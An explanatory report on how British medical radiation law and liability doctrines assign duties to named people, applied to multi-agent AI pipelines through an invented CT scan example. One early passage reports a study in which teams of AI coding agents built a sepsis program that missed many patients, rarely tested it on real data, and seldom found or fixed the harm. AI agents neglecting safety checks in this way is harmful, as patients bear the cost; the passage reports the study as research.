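# Assigning named human duty-holders to each step of multi-agent AI pipelines

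## What a duty-holder is and how AI agents delegate

Some laws divide a risky activity into roles and place a legal duty on whoever fills each one. For every X-ray or CT scan, for example, British medical radiation law gives separate duties to an employer, a referrer, a practitioner and an operator.

Such laws took shape when people did all the work, but AI agents can now do some of it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. Several agents can form a pipeline, in which each handles part of a task and passes work to others. If a pipeline requests, checks and interprets a scan, it is no longer obvious who, if anyone, fills the listed roles.

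### Duty, liability, blame and ownership

A duty-holder is a person or organisation to whom the law assigns a stated duty in advance, whether or not harm follows. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines the term more narrowly as the "person or organisation that creates the risk". Under laws that list roles, the duty-holder is instead whoever took on the role.

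The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* shows what "in advance" means. Under section 33, failing to discharge one of the Act's general duties is an offence. HSE's *Health and safety law (criminal law)* explains that nobody need have been harmed; a risk of harm is enough. An inspector can start a case over an unguarded blade in a factory where no one has ever been injured.

Liability means having to pay or face punishment after a harm or a breach. According to HSE's *Health and safety at work*, an employer may owe compensation for its own negligence and for that of someone who works for it. So a hospital can be liable for a bad scan even if no named person had the task of checking the request. Liability compensates the patient afterwards, but it prompts hospitals to have someone check the request beforehand only in so far as they want to avoid paying.

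Moral responsibility usually depends on what someone knew and could control, and it can fall on people to whom no statute gives a role. A visitor who notices that the wrong patient is on the trolley and keeps quiet may well deserve blame. The word "responsibility" covers all of these ideas, and *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014) examines four meanings that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished: having the duties of a position, having caused something, being open to punishment or blame, and having the mental capacities that blame presupposes. A duty-holder is responsible in the first sense. An AI agent that picks the wrong scan settings is responsible only in the second. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) repeats the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. However,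 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a continuing dispute over whether only humans can bear moral responsibility. Role lists don't depend on how that dispute is resolved, since they place duties on people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither.

Owning a system is also different from holding a duty for it. In 1996 Nissenbaum listed "ownership without liability" among the barriers to accountability in computing, meaning that software firms own their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the results. Conversely, a hospital that buys software may own none of the code and still owe the patient a duty.

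The duty-holder may be a company, and much safety law does not require a named person. A named person is an identified human being, as opposed to a company or a job title; "the duty radiologist" is a job title, and someone has to check the rota to identify the person. HSE's guidance on prosecuting directors says that a company acts only through its people, so an offence by the company probably involves some personal failure as well, but HSE does not automatically prosecute those individuals. HSE's *Sample informations*, which are model wordings for criminal charges, include separate wordings for charging an employee with breaching their own duty to take reasonable care (section 7) and for charging a director or manager over an offence that the company committed (section 37).

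This matters for AI agents because some duties are duties to make a judgement. A company can pay a fine or buy a better scanner, but a human has always read the request and decided whether the patient needs the scan.

### Why laws list roles

Even without AI, one person requests a CT scan, another approves it, a third runs the machine, and a fourth reads the images. Each can reasonably assume that a colleague has checked whatever they did not. The doctor expects the radiology department to turn down a pointless request, while the department expects the doctor to have examined the patient.

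When harm follows, it is hard to say who should answer for it. Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands, and Cooper and colleagues describe the four levels at which it arises in computing. Nobody in a company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, one system depends on others, and the hardware can be at fault as well as the code. They argue that machine learning makes the problem worse because developers now build on pre-trained models that were themselves made by many people.

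A list of roles addresses the problem before anything goes wrong. Each contributor can know which check is theirs, and an inspector can ask one person why a check was missed. For example, *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), the European law that Britain's medical radiation rules implement, places every medical exposure under a practitioner's clinical responsibility.

Some experimental evidence suggests that naming one checker works better than urging everybody to check, though it comes from software agents, not hospital staff. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers gave the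 job either to a single agent or to a team in which a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the lone agent's, by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with the two least capable. In the transcripts, the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover the harm to patients, and to try to repair it after discovering it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

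Having agents review one another's code did not close the gap, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, closed it for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points) and the three behaviours explained them less well. All the models came from one company. The experiment is only an analogy for human staff, but it applies directly to pipelines, which may lack an effective check even when many agents review the work.

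### How agents pass work to one another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a software loop. The model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats the cycle.

In a pipeline, one agent, the orchestrator, receives the goal, divides it, and starts sub-agents to do the parts. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, describes the arrangement in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Several sub-agents can run at the same time. Each has its own context (the text the model can see while it works) and a short list of permitted tools. Each returns its result to the orchestrator, which merges the results or starts another round.

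A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, data or permission to another, often in a few sentences of ordinary language. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, the orchestrator describes a subtask in words, and the sub-agent interprets them and returns only the result, not its reasoning. This is deliberate, because it keeps the orchestrator's context uncluttered. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the drawback as a problem of many hands, in which the orchestrator has nominal authority but can see little of how a sub-agent reached its answer, and the sub-agent works without the wider context. In a human organisation, the chain of command would settle who bears ultimate responsibility, but the agents have no equivalent.

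Permissions pass along the same route. A person delegates authority to an agent, which may pass parts of it to another agent, and the resulting chain forms only while the system is running, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes. Information can be lost along the way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent a partial description; the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. Authority should also narrow at each handoff, so that an agent asked to summarise a record does not gain the power to alter it, but often no explicit rule enforces this.

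Nobody has to fix the steps in advance, either. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) creates sub-agents as it goes and chooses an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model for each one. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction useful for law between the goal, which the human user sets, and the means, which the system chooses. They argue that regulation assumes the humans in a regulated organisation know the risks of an activity and can control them, and that this assumption weakens once software chooses the means. Some pipelines are much simpler. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a routing agent passes the entire original query to one specialist agent, so little of the user's request can get lost.

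The parts of a workflow often come from different suppliers. One firm may provide the model, another the orchestration software and a third the tools. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, observe that legal duties tied to particular roles "do not map cleanly" onto the whole. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its eventual use, while the user knows the use but perhaps not the weaknesses. The firm that adapts the model sits between them, often with less technical skill than the developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees remaining gaps in liability law, above all for model developers.

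### A CT scan arranged by five agents

Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design, except in software development. The hospital example is therefore invented. Its orchestrator has the goal of getting patients who need a CT scan from the entry in their record to the follow-up appointment. It runs five agents, and one step in the middle is assigned to a human.

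| Step | Who or what does it | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An agent drafts a CT request from the patient's record | A draft request |
| Guideline check | An agent compares the request with referral guidelines | A pass or a refusal, with a reason |
| Settings | An agent chooses the scan settings, which affect radiation dose and image quality | Instructions for the scanner |
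| Scan | A radiographer runs the scanner | The images |
| Interpretation | An agent interprets the images | A report of findings |
| Follow-up | An agent writes to the patient and books follow-up | A letter and an appointment |

Three organisations each control part of this system. The hospital decided to use it, sets its goal and gives it access to patient records. A software vendor built the orchestrator and wrote the standing instructions for the five agents. A model developer trained the language model they all run on, and can replace it with a new version.

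Suppose a patient had a chest CT scan two weeks ago at another hospital, and a scanned letter deep in the record mentions it. The drafting agent leaves the letter out of its request. The checking agent sees the request but not the record, and correctly finds that the request fits the guidelines. The settings agent picks sensible settings. The radiographer sees an approved request with complete instructions and scans the patient, who receives a second dose of radiation for images that already exist. Artzt and deVadoss warn more generally in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that later agents may treat an early fault as fact and turn it into an irreversible act before any human reviews the chain. Four of the five agents could pass an audit of their own subtask, and the fifth, the drafting agent, made the slip but cannot hold a duty.

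For each step in the table, we need to establish whether the law names a role for it, whether a person could fill that role given the pipeline's speed and how much of it anyone can see, and whether that person actually made the judgement the role requires.

The answers can differ within a single step. The law may name a role for requesting a scan, a doctor may be qualified to fill it, and the doctor's name may appear on a request that the doctor never opened. Artzt and deVadoss want the parties to allocate responsibility explicitly in advance, and Reid and colleagues want an identifiable, answerable party for every agent. Either measure would put a name beside the step, but neither would show whether that person judged anything on the day. HSE warns employers, "Paperwork alone does not prove that you're complying with the law." That warning applies with some force to a pipeline that fills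 in its own forms.

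## The four roles in British medical radiation law

In the invented hospital, AI agents take over steps for which British law already assigns duties to people. Those duties come from *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* (2017), which apply in England, Wales and Scotland and closely resemble an earlier set from 2000. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) changed the 2017 regulations from 1 October 2024. Northern Ireland has its own version and had not adopted the 2024 changes by August 2026.

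Breaching the regulations is an offence because regulation 18 puts them under the enforcement provisions of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act. Regulation 19 gives a defence to a defendant who took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence.

Two non-binding guidance documents explain how to comply. Inspectors may consult the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* when they decide whether to act, but it states that only a court can rule on what the regulations mean. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), written with radiographers' and medical physicists' bodies, is more detailed and works through scenarios. The guidance's non-binding status matters most for software, because the firmest statements about AI appear only there.

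### Who may fill each role

An "exposure" here means exposing a person to ionising radiation, as a CT scan does. Four kinds of duty-holder share the duties.

| Role | Who may fill it | Central duty | Training required by the regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Any person or organisation that carries out exposures as a business or other undertaking, or engages others to do so | Write the procedures and take steps to make the others follow them | None |
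| Referrer | A registered health care professional whom the employer has entitled to refer patients | Give the practitioner enough medical data to judge the request | None |
| Practitioner | A registered health care professional whom the employer has entitled to take responsibility for justification | Decide whether the exposure brings a sufficient net benefit | Yes |
| Operator | "Any person" whom the employer has entitled to carry out practical aspects | Carry out those tasks and keep the dose as low as reasonably practicable | Yes |

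A registered health care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or radiographer, belongs to a profession with a statutory regulator, but an operator does not have to. In a public hospital, the "employer" is normally the NHS trust that runs it; the term has little to do with who pays the salaries. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each organisation to designate a senior individual, usually the chief executive, to make sure the employer's duties are fulfilled.

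Even a doctor can act as a referrer, practitioner or operator only after the employer has entitled them, which means authorising them to act in that role within a stated scope of practice. The scope can be narrow. In one of the college's examples, a nurse in a specialist clinic may refer only certain groups of patients, and only for a chest X-ray before treatment. Practitioners and operators must be trained and assessed as competent before they are entitled. Schedule 2 requires a written procedure "to identify individuals entitled to act" in each role, and the government's guidance says the procedure can identify them by profession, grade or name. The college adds that an employer who entitles a whole group must still be able to identify each member.

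Duty-holders can be entitled on paper without knowing much about their entitlement. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Post-Implementation Review of Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R) 2017* (2023) reports that in two successive years Welsh inspectors found duty-holders whose employers had not formally told them of their entitlement and scope. It also cites a survey of 406 orthopaedic surgeons, who often use X-rays while operating. Of these, 89% knew what the regulations' initials stood for, but 79% were unfamiliar with the duties that the regulations place on employees.

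### One CT scan, from request to report

Suppose a ward doctor wants a chest CT for a patient with a persistent cough. The trust, as the employer, must already have written procedures on at least sixteen matters, from identifying patients to cancelling referrals. It must have protocols for its standard types of scan, keep training records for practitioners and operators, and give referrers guidelines that include typical radiation doses.

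The ward doctor acts as referrer. A referral is a request, which the radiology department can turn down. Regulation 10(5) requires the doctor to supply enough relevant medical data, such as "previous diagnostic information", for someone else to judge the request. If the patient had a chest CT at another hospital two weeks ago, the request should mention it. Since 2024 the referrer has also had a direct duty to comply with the employer's procedures. Before that, regulation 10(1) bound only practitioners and operators, though the employer had to take steps to make referrers comply.

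The request goes to a practitioner, here a consultant radiologist, for justification. The radiologist must decide whether the scan offers a sufficient net benefit, and regulation 11(2) lists what to weigh:

- the purpose of the scan and the characteristics of this patient
- the possible benefits to the patient and to society
- the harm the radiation may do to the patient
- alternatives that would serve the same purpose with less radiation or none

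The radiologist must take account of whatever data the referrer supplied. No regulation expressly requires the radiologist to search the record for what the referrer left out, although guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists says practitioners should review relevant earlier investigations. So if the ward doctor omits the earlier scan, the failure under binding law is most plainly the ward doctor's.

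The college distinguishes justification, an "intellectual process", from authorisation, the documented confirmation that justification has taken place, such as a signature or an electronic password. Regulation 11(1) requires both. A radiologist who signs a batch of requests without reading them has authorised the scans without justifying them, and the signatures would look the same as if the radiologist had read the requests.

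The radiographer who runs the scanner is an operator. Under regulation 11(1), "a person must not" carry out an exposure unless a practitioner has justified it and someone has authorised it, so those steps concern the radiographer too. According to the college, the operator must be able to identify the referrer and the practitioner before each exposure. Someone must also confirm who the patient is and, where relevant, ask about pregnancy. The college recommends asking patients to state their name, date of birth and address. The operator must then choose equipment and methods that keep the dose as low as reasonably practicable for the purpose of the scan. If one person checks the patient's identity and another starts the scan, both are operators, and under regulation 10(4) each is responsible for the practical aspects they carry out.

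Finally, a radiologist reads the images and writes a report. This is clinical evaluation, which the 2024 amendment defined as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". The regulations count it among the practical aspects of an exposure, so a consultant radiologist who reports a scan is acting as an operator, the same legal role as the person who pressed the button. An intensive care doctor who checks the position of a tube on a chest X-ray and treats the patient accordingly is also acting as an operator, since the college counts any assessment of an image that affects the patient's care as a clinical evaluation.

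The employer must take steps to ensure that a clinical evaluation is recorded for each exposure, except for exposures of people who are only there to support a patient. The college treats the evaluation as the last part of justification, reasoning that a scan nobody interprets cannot benefit the patient enough to outweigh the risk from the radiation.

If the employer has reason to believe that a patient received significantly more radiation than was proportionate, it must investigate at once. Unless the investigation rules this out beyond reasonable doubt, the employer must also notify the enforcing authority, which in England is the Care Quality Commission.

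### Authorising by guidelines

A radiologist cannot always deal with each request as it arrives. When it is "not practicable" for the practitioner to authorise an exposure, Regulation 11(5) requires an operator to authorise it, following guidelines that the practitioner has issued.

The Royal College of Radiologists illustrates the effect with two scenarios in which a radiographer receives a request. In the first, the radiographer, whom the employer has entitled as a practitioner, weighs benefit against risk, looks at earlier images, considers other techniques, and then authorises the scan. In the second, the radiographer compares the request with criteria that the lead consultant radiologist wrote in advance. If the request fits, the radiographer authorises the scan as an operator, and the absent consultant is the practitioner who justified it. The two cases might look much the same to an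 observer, but a different person is legally responsible for the judgement in each.

Under the second arrangement, the college requires one named practitioner to issue the guidelines and take responsibility for justifying every exposure that operators authorise under them. If that practitioner leaves, another must review the guidelines and take over the responsibility. The criteria must be precise enough for the operator to apply without making a judgement, so they cannot require the operator to consider whether an ultrasound would do instead. A request that falls outside the criteria must go to a practitioner.

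Most of these conditions come from guidance, which is more permissive than the regulation in one respect. The college accepts the use of guidelines "to facilitate more timely patient pathways", but regulation 11(5) applies only where authorisation by the practitioner is not practicable. A court might read that condition more strictly than busy departments do.

This arrangement is also somewhat at odds with the list in regulation 11(2), under which a practitioner is supposed to weigh the characteristics of the individual. A consultant who wrote the criteria last year has never heard of this patient. The college answers that the consultant did the intellectual work when drafting the criteria. That is plausible for routine cases, where the relevant characteristics are few and predictable, but less convincing for patients with an unusual history that the criteria do not mention. Such patients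 depend on the operator noticing that something does not fit. Still, British practice already accepts that a named person can justify scans in advance, by rule, for patients whom that person never considers individually.

### One person in several roles

The regulations allow one person to fill more than one of the four roles. Under regulation 2(2), that person owes all the duties of each. A surgeon who uses live X-ray images to place pins in a broken hip may be referrer, practitioner and operator for the same exposure. A dentist who owns the practice may also be the employer, and must then both write the procedures and follow them.

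Employers still entitle people separately for each role. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a radiographer who both justifies and reports X-rays of arms and legs. The employer entitles that radiographer as a practitioner to justify the X-rays and as an operator to report them, with a separate scope of practice for each.

The list of roles gives each duty an owner, but it does not guarantee that a second person looks at the request. When the dentist decides that a patient needs an X-ray, no colleague has to agree. The patient is protected because the dentist has to address each question in turn (is there enough information, is the benefit sufficient, is the dose as low as it should be?) and because an inspector may later ask for the answers.

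### Passing work to other people and other employers

Much of the work on a scan is delegated, and whether responsibility is transferred too depends on who receives the work. Under regulation 10(3), the employer or the practitioner may allocate practical aspects to individuals entitled to carry them out. The entitled person who does the task is an operator and is responsible for it. A student radiographer under direct supervision is not an operator, and the supervising operator remains fully responsible for what the student does. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the supervisor must agree to oversee the task before it starts, and the student must know who is supervising.

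The college's general principle is that "Legal responsibility cannot be delegated." A duty-holder may give a task to a competent colleague but must still oversee, review or check the work, and sign for it. The college also advises against unnecessary delegation, which it describes as a known cause of patient safety events.

Under the government's guidance, the employer also cannot pass its legal duties to another person. A trust may ask its clinical lead for radiology to run the whole system, including deciding whom to entitle, but if the lead entitles an untrained operator, the trust is still responsible. This is the guidance's interpretation of the regulations, which place each duty on "the employer" but contain no general clause against transferring duties.

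The separate operator role is partly a British invention. DHSC calls it an additional duty-holder role and says that in EU member states the clinician takes responsibility for the whole process. That slightly overstates the difference, because *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* also refers to people entitled to carry out practical aspects. However, its chapter on *Medical Exposures* refers to practical aspects that the practitioner or the organisation may have "delegated", while the British regulation uses "allocated" and makes the operator responsible for them. The 2024 amendment separated the roles further by changing the definition of a practitioner from someone entitled to take responsibility for "an individual exposure" to someone entitled to take responsibility for "the justification of" one, though practitioners keep some other duties, such as helping to keep doses low.

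A scan can also involve more than one employer, as when a hospital sends its images overnight to a company whose radiologists report them from elsewhere. Since October 2024, regulation 6A has required employers to co-operate where two or more of them are involved in referring, justifying or carrying out exposures, or practical aspects of them, for the same individual. They must co-operate as far as necessary for each to have access to information about the exposure and comply with its own duties. Under the government's guidance, employers in the overnight reporting example should share the reporting radiologists' training records and qualifications.

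Regulation 6A does not settle which employer is responsible for each function. The guidance suggests that it will usually be the one best placed to perform it, and the college wants the employers to write down whose procedures apply, who entitles the staff and who investigates mistakes. In one of the college's scenarios, a radiologist working for an outside company justifies an urgent CT scan by phone at night but cannot log in to the hospital's system. The radiographer checks that the radiologist is on the list of outsiders the hospital has entitled, takes the authorisation verbally, and records the radiologist as the practitioner.

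Longer chains need a rule for deciding which of several people is the practitioner. The college imagines two trusts that share a scanning service using radioactive tracers. A specialist at Trust B justifies a scan, but Trust B has no free slot, so the patient goes to Trust A. Trust A has not entitled Trust B's specialist, but one of its own practitioners has issued guidelines under which operators may authorise any such scan that a Trust B specialist has already justified. The practitioner in law for the scan that takes place is the one at Trust A, who may never have seen the request. This arrangement makes it clear whom to ask about the scan, but it names someone other than the person who considered the patient's case.

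The scope of regulation 6A is uncertain. Both guidance documents describe employers who are involved in the same exposure or working together. But the regulation applies where two employers carry out exposures "in respect of the same individual", which could cover two hospitals that scan one patient a fortnight apart with no arrangement between them. On that wider reading, the hospital that performed the first chest CT would have to co-operate in making the second hospital aware of the scan.

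### How software entered the text

The regulations did not originally mention software that interprets images. DHSC concluded in its 2023 review that they "would benefit from being amended" because of advances such as AI. It described its consultation as "light-touch". Officials contacted eight professional groups, received five written responses, and also heard from the inspectorates. Every consultee supported including AI as "an optional equipment choice", and two of the proposed amendments concerned AI.

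The review also judged that wholly autonomous AI radiology was unlikely within ten years and that AI in healthcare would assist people for the foreseeable future. The only source it cites for that forecast is a prize-winning essay from 2022. The department therefore considered autonomous reporting shortly before the law changed, but set it aside as remote on thin evidence.

The 2024 amendment added "(including any software)" to the definition of equipment. The definition already covered things that deliver radiation to a person and things that directly control or influence how much the person receives. The amendment added a third category, anything that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation", so a program that highlights possible fractures on an X-ray is now legally equipment, as the X-ray tube is.

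As the employer, the trust must therefore test the program before first use and at regular intervals afterwards, and decide what counts as acceptable performance. It must also list the program in an inventory, recording the software company, brand name, current version, year of first installation and the year that version entered clinical use. An inspector can use the inventory to find out which version a hospital was running, but the inventory rule does not require the hospital to record which reports the program influenced.

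The regulations do not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "autonomous". The statement that interpretation software "cannot be used autonomously" comes from the government's guidance. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, written for software developers, goes further, stating that only trained human operators can be responsible for clinical evaluation and that AI cannot legally replace human decisions. The Royal College of Radiologists, citing regulation 10(3), extends the restriction to every practical aspect of an exposure, allowing AI only to assist.

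The regulations support this reading, though less directly than the guidance implies. Clinical evaluation is a practical aspect, and regulation 10(3) allows practical aspects to be allocated to "individuals". An operator is a "person" and must have completed training that includes practical experience. The reference to software that "assists an operator" also implies that there is an operator. However, regulation 12(9) requires the employer to ensure that a clinical evaluation is recorded but doesn't state who must make it, and the definition of clinical evaluation mentions interpretation without specifying who interprets. If a hospital let a program report scans alone, a prosecutor would have to build the case from the definitions, because no regulation explicitly forbids it. The guidance's reading is probably the stronger one, since the regulations authorise only operators to perform practical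 aspects.

The question hardly arises for the uses that the 2024 amendment was meant to cover. The college describes a hospital introducing fracture-detection software in its emergency department. The hospital first runs the program without letting it affect care, then adds it to the inventory, trains the doctors and nurse practitioners who will use it, and extends their scope of practice to cover it. Each of them must still examine all the images, including the parts that the program did not highlight, and is responsible for the evaluation recorded in the patient's notes.

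## Passing on a task without passing on the duty

The Royal College of Radiologists' principle that legal responsibility cannot be delegated depends on what "delegated" means. Lawyers use the word for at least four things, each governed by a different legal doctrine. Someone can give out a task, give another person authority to bind them, try to transfer a duty, or let another person act in their name.

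| What "delegation" means | Example | Doctrine | What the delegate must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving out a task | A hospital trust has its radiologist read a scan | Vicarious liability | Commit a legal wrong |
| Giving authority to bind someone | A trust's purchasing manager signs a contract for a scanner | Agency and sub-agency | Consent to act, and owe duties in return |
| Transferring a duty | A trust pays an outside firm to treat patients and hopes to shed the risk | Non-delegable duties, which prevent the transfer | Be negligent |
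| Acting in another's name | A civil servant signs an order as the minister | The Carltona principle | Exercise judgement as an official |

All four doctrines developed around delegates who were people or companies. Engineers also call it delegation when an orchestrator gives a sub-agent a subtask and a login credential, and that handoff can resemble the arrangement in any row of the table.

### Authority to bind someone

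The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. English law is similar. An agent can change the principal's legal position, so if a trust authorises its purchasing manager to buy scanners and the manager orders one, the trust owes the price. If the manager orders something the trust did not authorise, the trust can refuse to pay, unless it led the seller to believe that the manager had authority to buy it.

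An agent needs authority to appoint a sub-agent. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, the sub-agent then acts for the principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. In a chain of human agents, someone is therefore responsible at every step.

An orchestrator and its sub-agents form the same kind of chain, but none of them can consent, owe loyalty or pay damages. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the handoffs inside a pipeline have no legal effect of their own, and a court would look for whoever used the whole system. The user is easy to identify when one person runs one program, but in the five-agent CT pipeline, the hospital sets the goal and the vendor wrote the standing instructions, so a court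 could plausibly describe either as the user.

Treating software as an instrument also removes a protection. A trust can disown a contract made by a manager who exceeded their authority, but it has no obvious way to do this when the contract was made through a tool. It would probably have to argue that the contract was a mistake, which usually depends on what someone knew.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a deal. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled them. Quoine argued that the deals rested on a mistake that B2C2, the trader who gained, must have known about. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and ruled for B2C2. Lord Mance, dissenting,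 would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices. The majority's test suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it is less useful for an AI agent whose programmer can't foresee how it will pursue a goal.

### When the person doing the work makes a mistake

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if the employer was not at fault. If a trust's radiologist carelessly misses a tumour, the patient can claim against the trust as well as the radiologist.

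The fullest account of what happens when software does the work is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. The Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind any court, but courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. It covers compensation under private law, and the consultation draft left out public law and regulation, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. The statement is therefore relevant to who pays an injured patient but has little to do with offences under the radiation regulations.

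The Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability requires another legal person to be liable first, and an AI system isn't a legal person. A trust could still be vicariously liable for a radiologist who used AI carelessly.

A trust that replaces a human reader with software therefore closes off the patient's simplest claim. The patient must instead show that some person was negligent, perhaps a manager who bought an unsuitable tool or a company that built a bad one. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out how the Taskforce expects such claims to go:

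- A radiologist owes the patient the same duty of care with or without AI.
- The maker of a specialised imaging tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect.
- The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses that it could not foresee.

The Taskforce also considers a professional who doesn't oversee an AI system's output likely to be negligent. How much oversight is required is open to argument. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* suggests that using AI may be more like referring a patient to a specialist than like supervising a junior doctor. A doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist doesn't repeat the cardiologist's work. If judges accept the comparison, a doctor who relied on a reputable system would be hard to fault, and according to the article, courts might then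 look for ways to make the institution liable.

Proof is another obstacle, since it may be impossible to reconstruct why a pipeline left something out. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks judges could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. The final statement also discusses harm that several parties contributed to but no single breach was enough to cause. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. Each may be liable for materially contributing to the harm. A patient might try the same argument against a hospital and a vendor, but would still need to show that each breached a duty.

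The Taskforce's approach to statements made by software is close to agency, though it doesn't call it that. According to A&O Shearman, if a business presents a chatbot as communicating with the business's authority, a court will probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. Fraud is harder to attribute because it requires a human who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. That person need not have reviewed the particular output, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it.

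### Duties that stay where they are

A person who hires a competent independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. Non-delegable duties are the exception. The name is slightly misleading, because the duty-holder may hand over all of the work but is still liable if the contractor does it badly. The radiation employer's duties similarly remain with the employer, though they come from regulations, whereas judges developed non-delegable duties.

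The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson that an outside contractor was running for the council. The Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent. Lord Sumption listed five features of such duties:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or otherwise especially vulnerable or dependent.
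2. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care, so that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is integral to the duty.
5. The third party has been negligent in performing that very function.

A hospital patient easily fits the first three. The Taskforce's draft didn't deal with these duties, but the final statement does, using the example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable for harm from a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the trust could not escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault. The trust could then seek a contribution from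 the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, unless their contract prevented this.

This closes much of the gap left by the absence of vicarious liability, but the fifth feature requires negligence by a third party, and software cannot be negligent. If the developer built the tool carelessly, the developer's negligence may satisfy the test. But good tools sometimes miss tumours even when the developer took every reasonable precaution. Nobody has then been negligent, so on a strict reading of *Woodland* the trust is not liable. A court could get round this by asking whether the tool performed as well as a competent radiologist would have. That seems a sensible extension, but it would be new. A contribution claim has a similar weakness, since the 1978 Act allows one only against someone who is also liable to the patient.

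Pipelines make the matter less certain. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce accepts that as agents and multi-agent systems become more autonomous, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing tort law further. Pinsent Masons concludes from the same statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. These views can both be right if developers become the obvious defendants before tort law has developed enough to hold them liable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised the more radical possibility of giving AI systems legal personality so that people could sue them.

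### Acting in the minister's name

Many British statutes give powers to a minister, and officials exercise most of them. The legal basis for this is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a food factory, and the owner objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene rejected the objection, reasoning that no minister could attend personally to so many functions and that constitutionally "the decision of such an official is, of course, the decision of the minister".

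The official's decision is treated as the minister's own, so strictly this isn't delegation, and the minister answers to Parliament for the result. The principle doesn't apply where Parliament intended the minister to decide personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. The law required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally, but a junior minister had made it.

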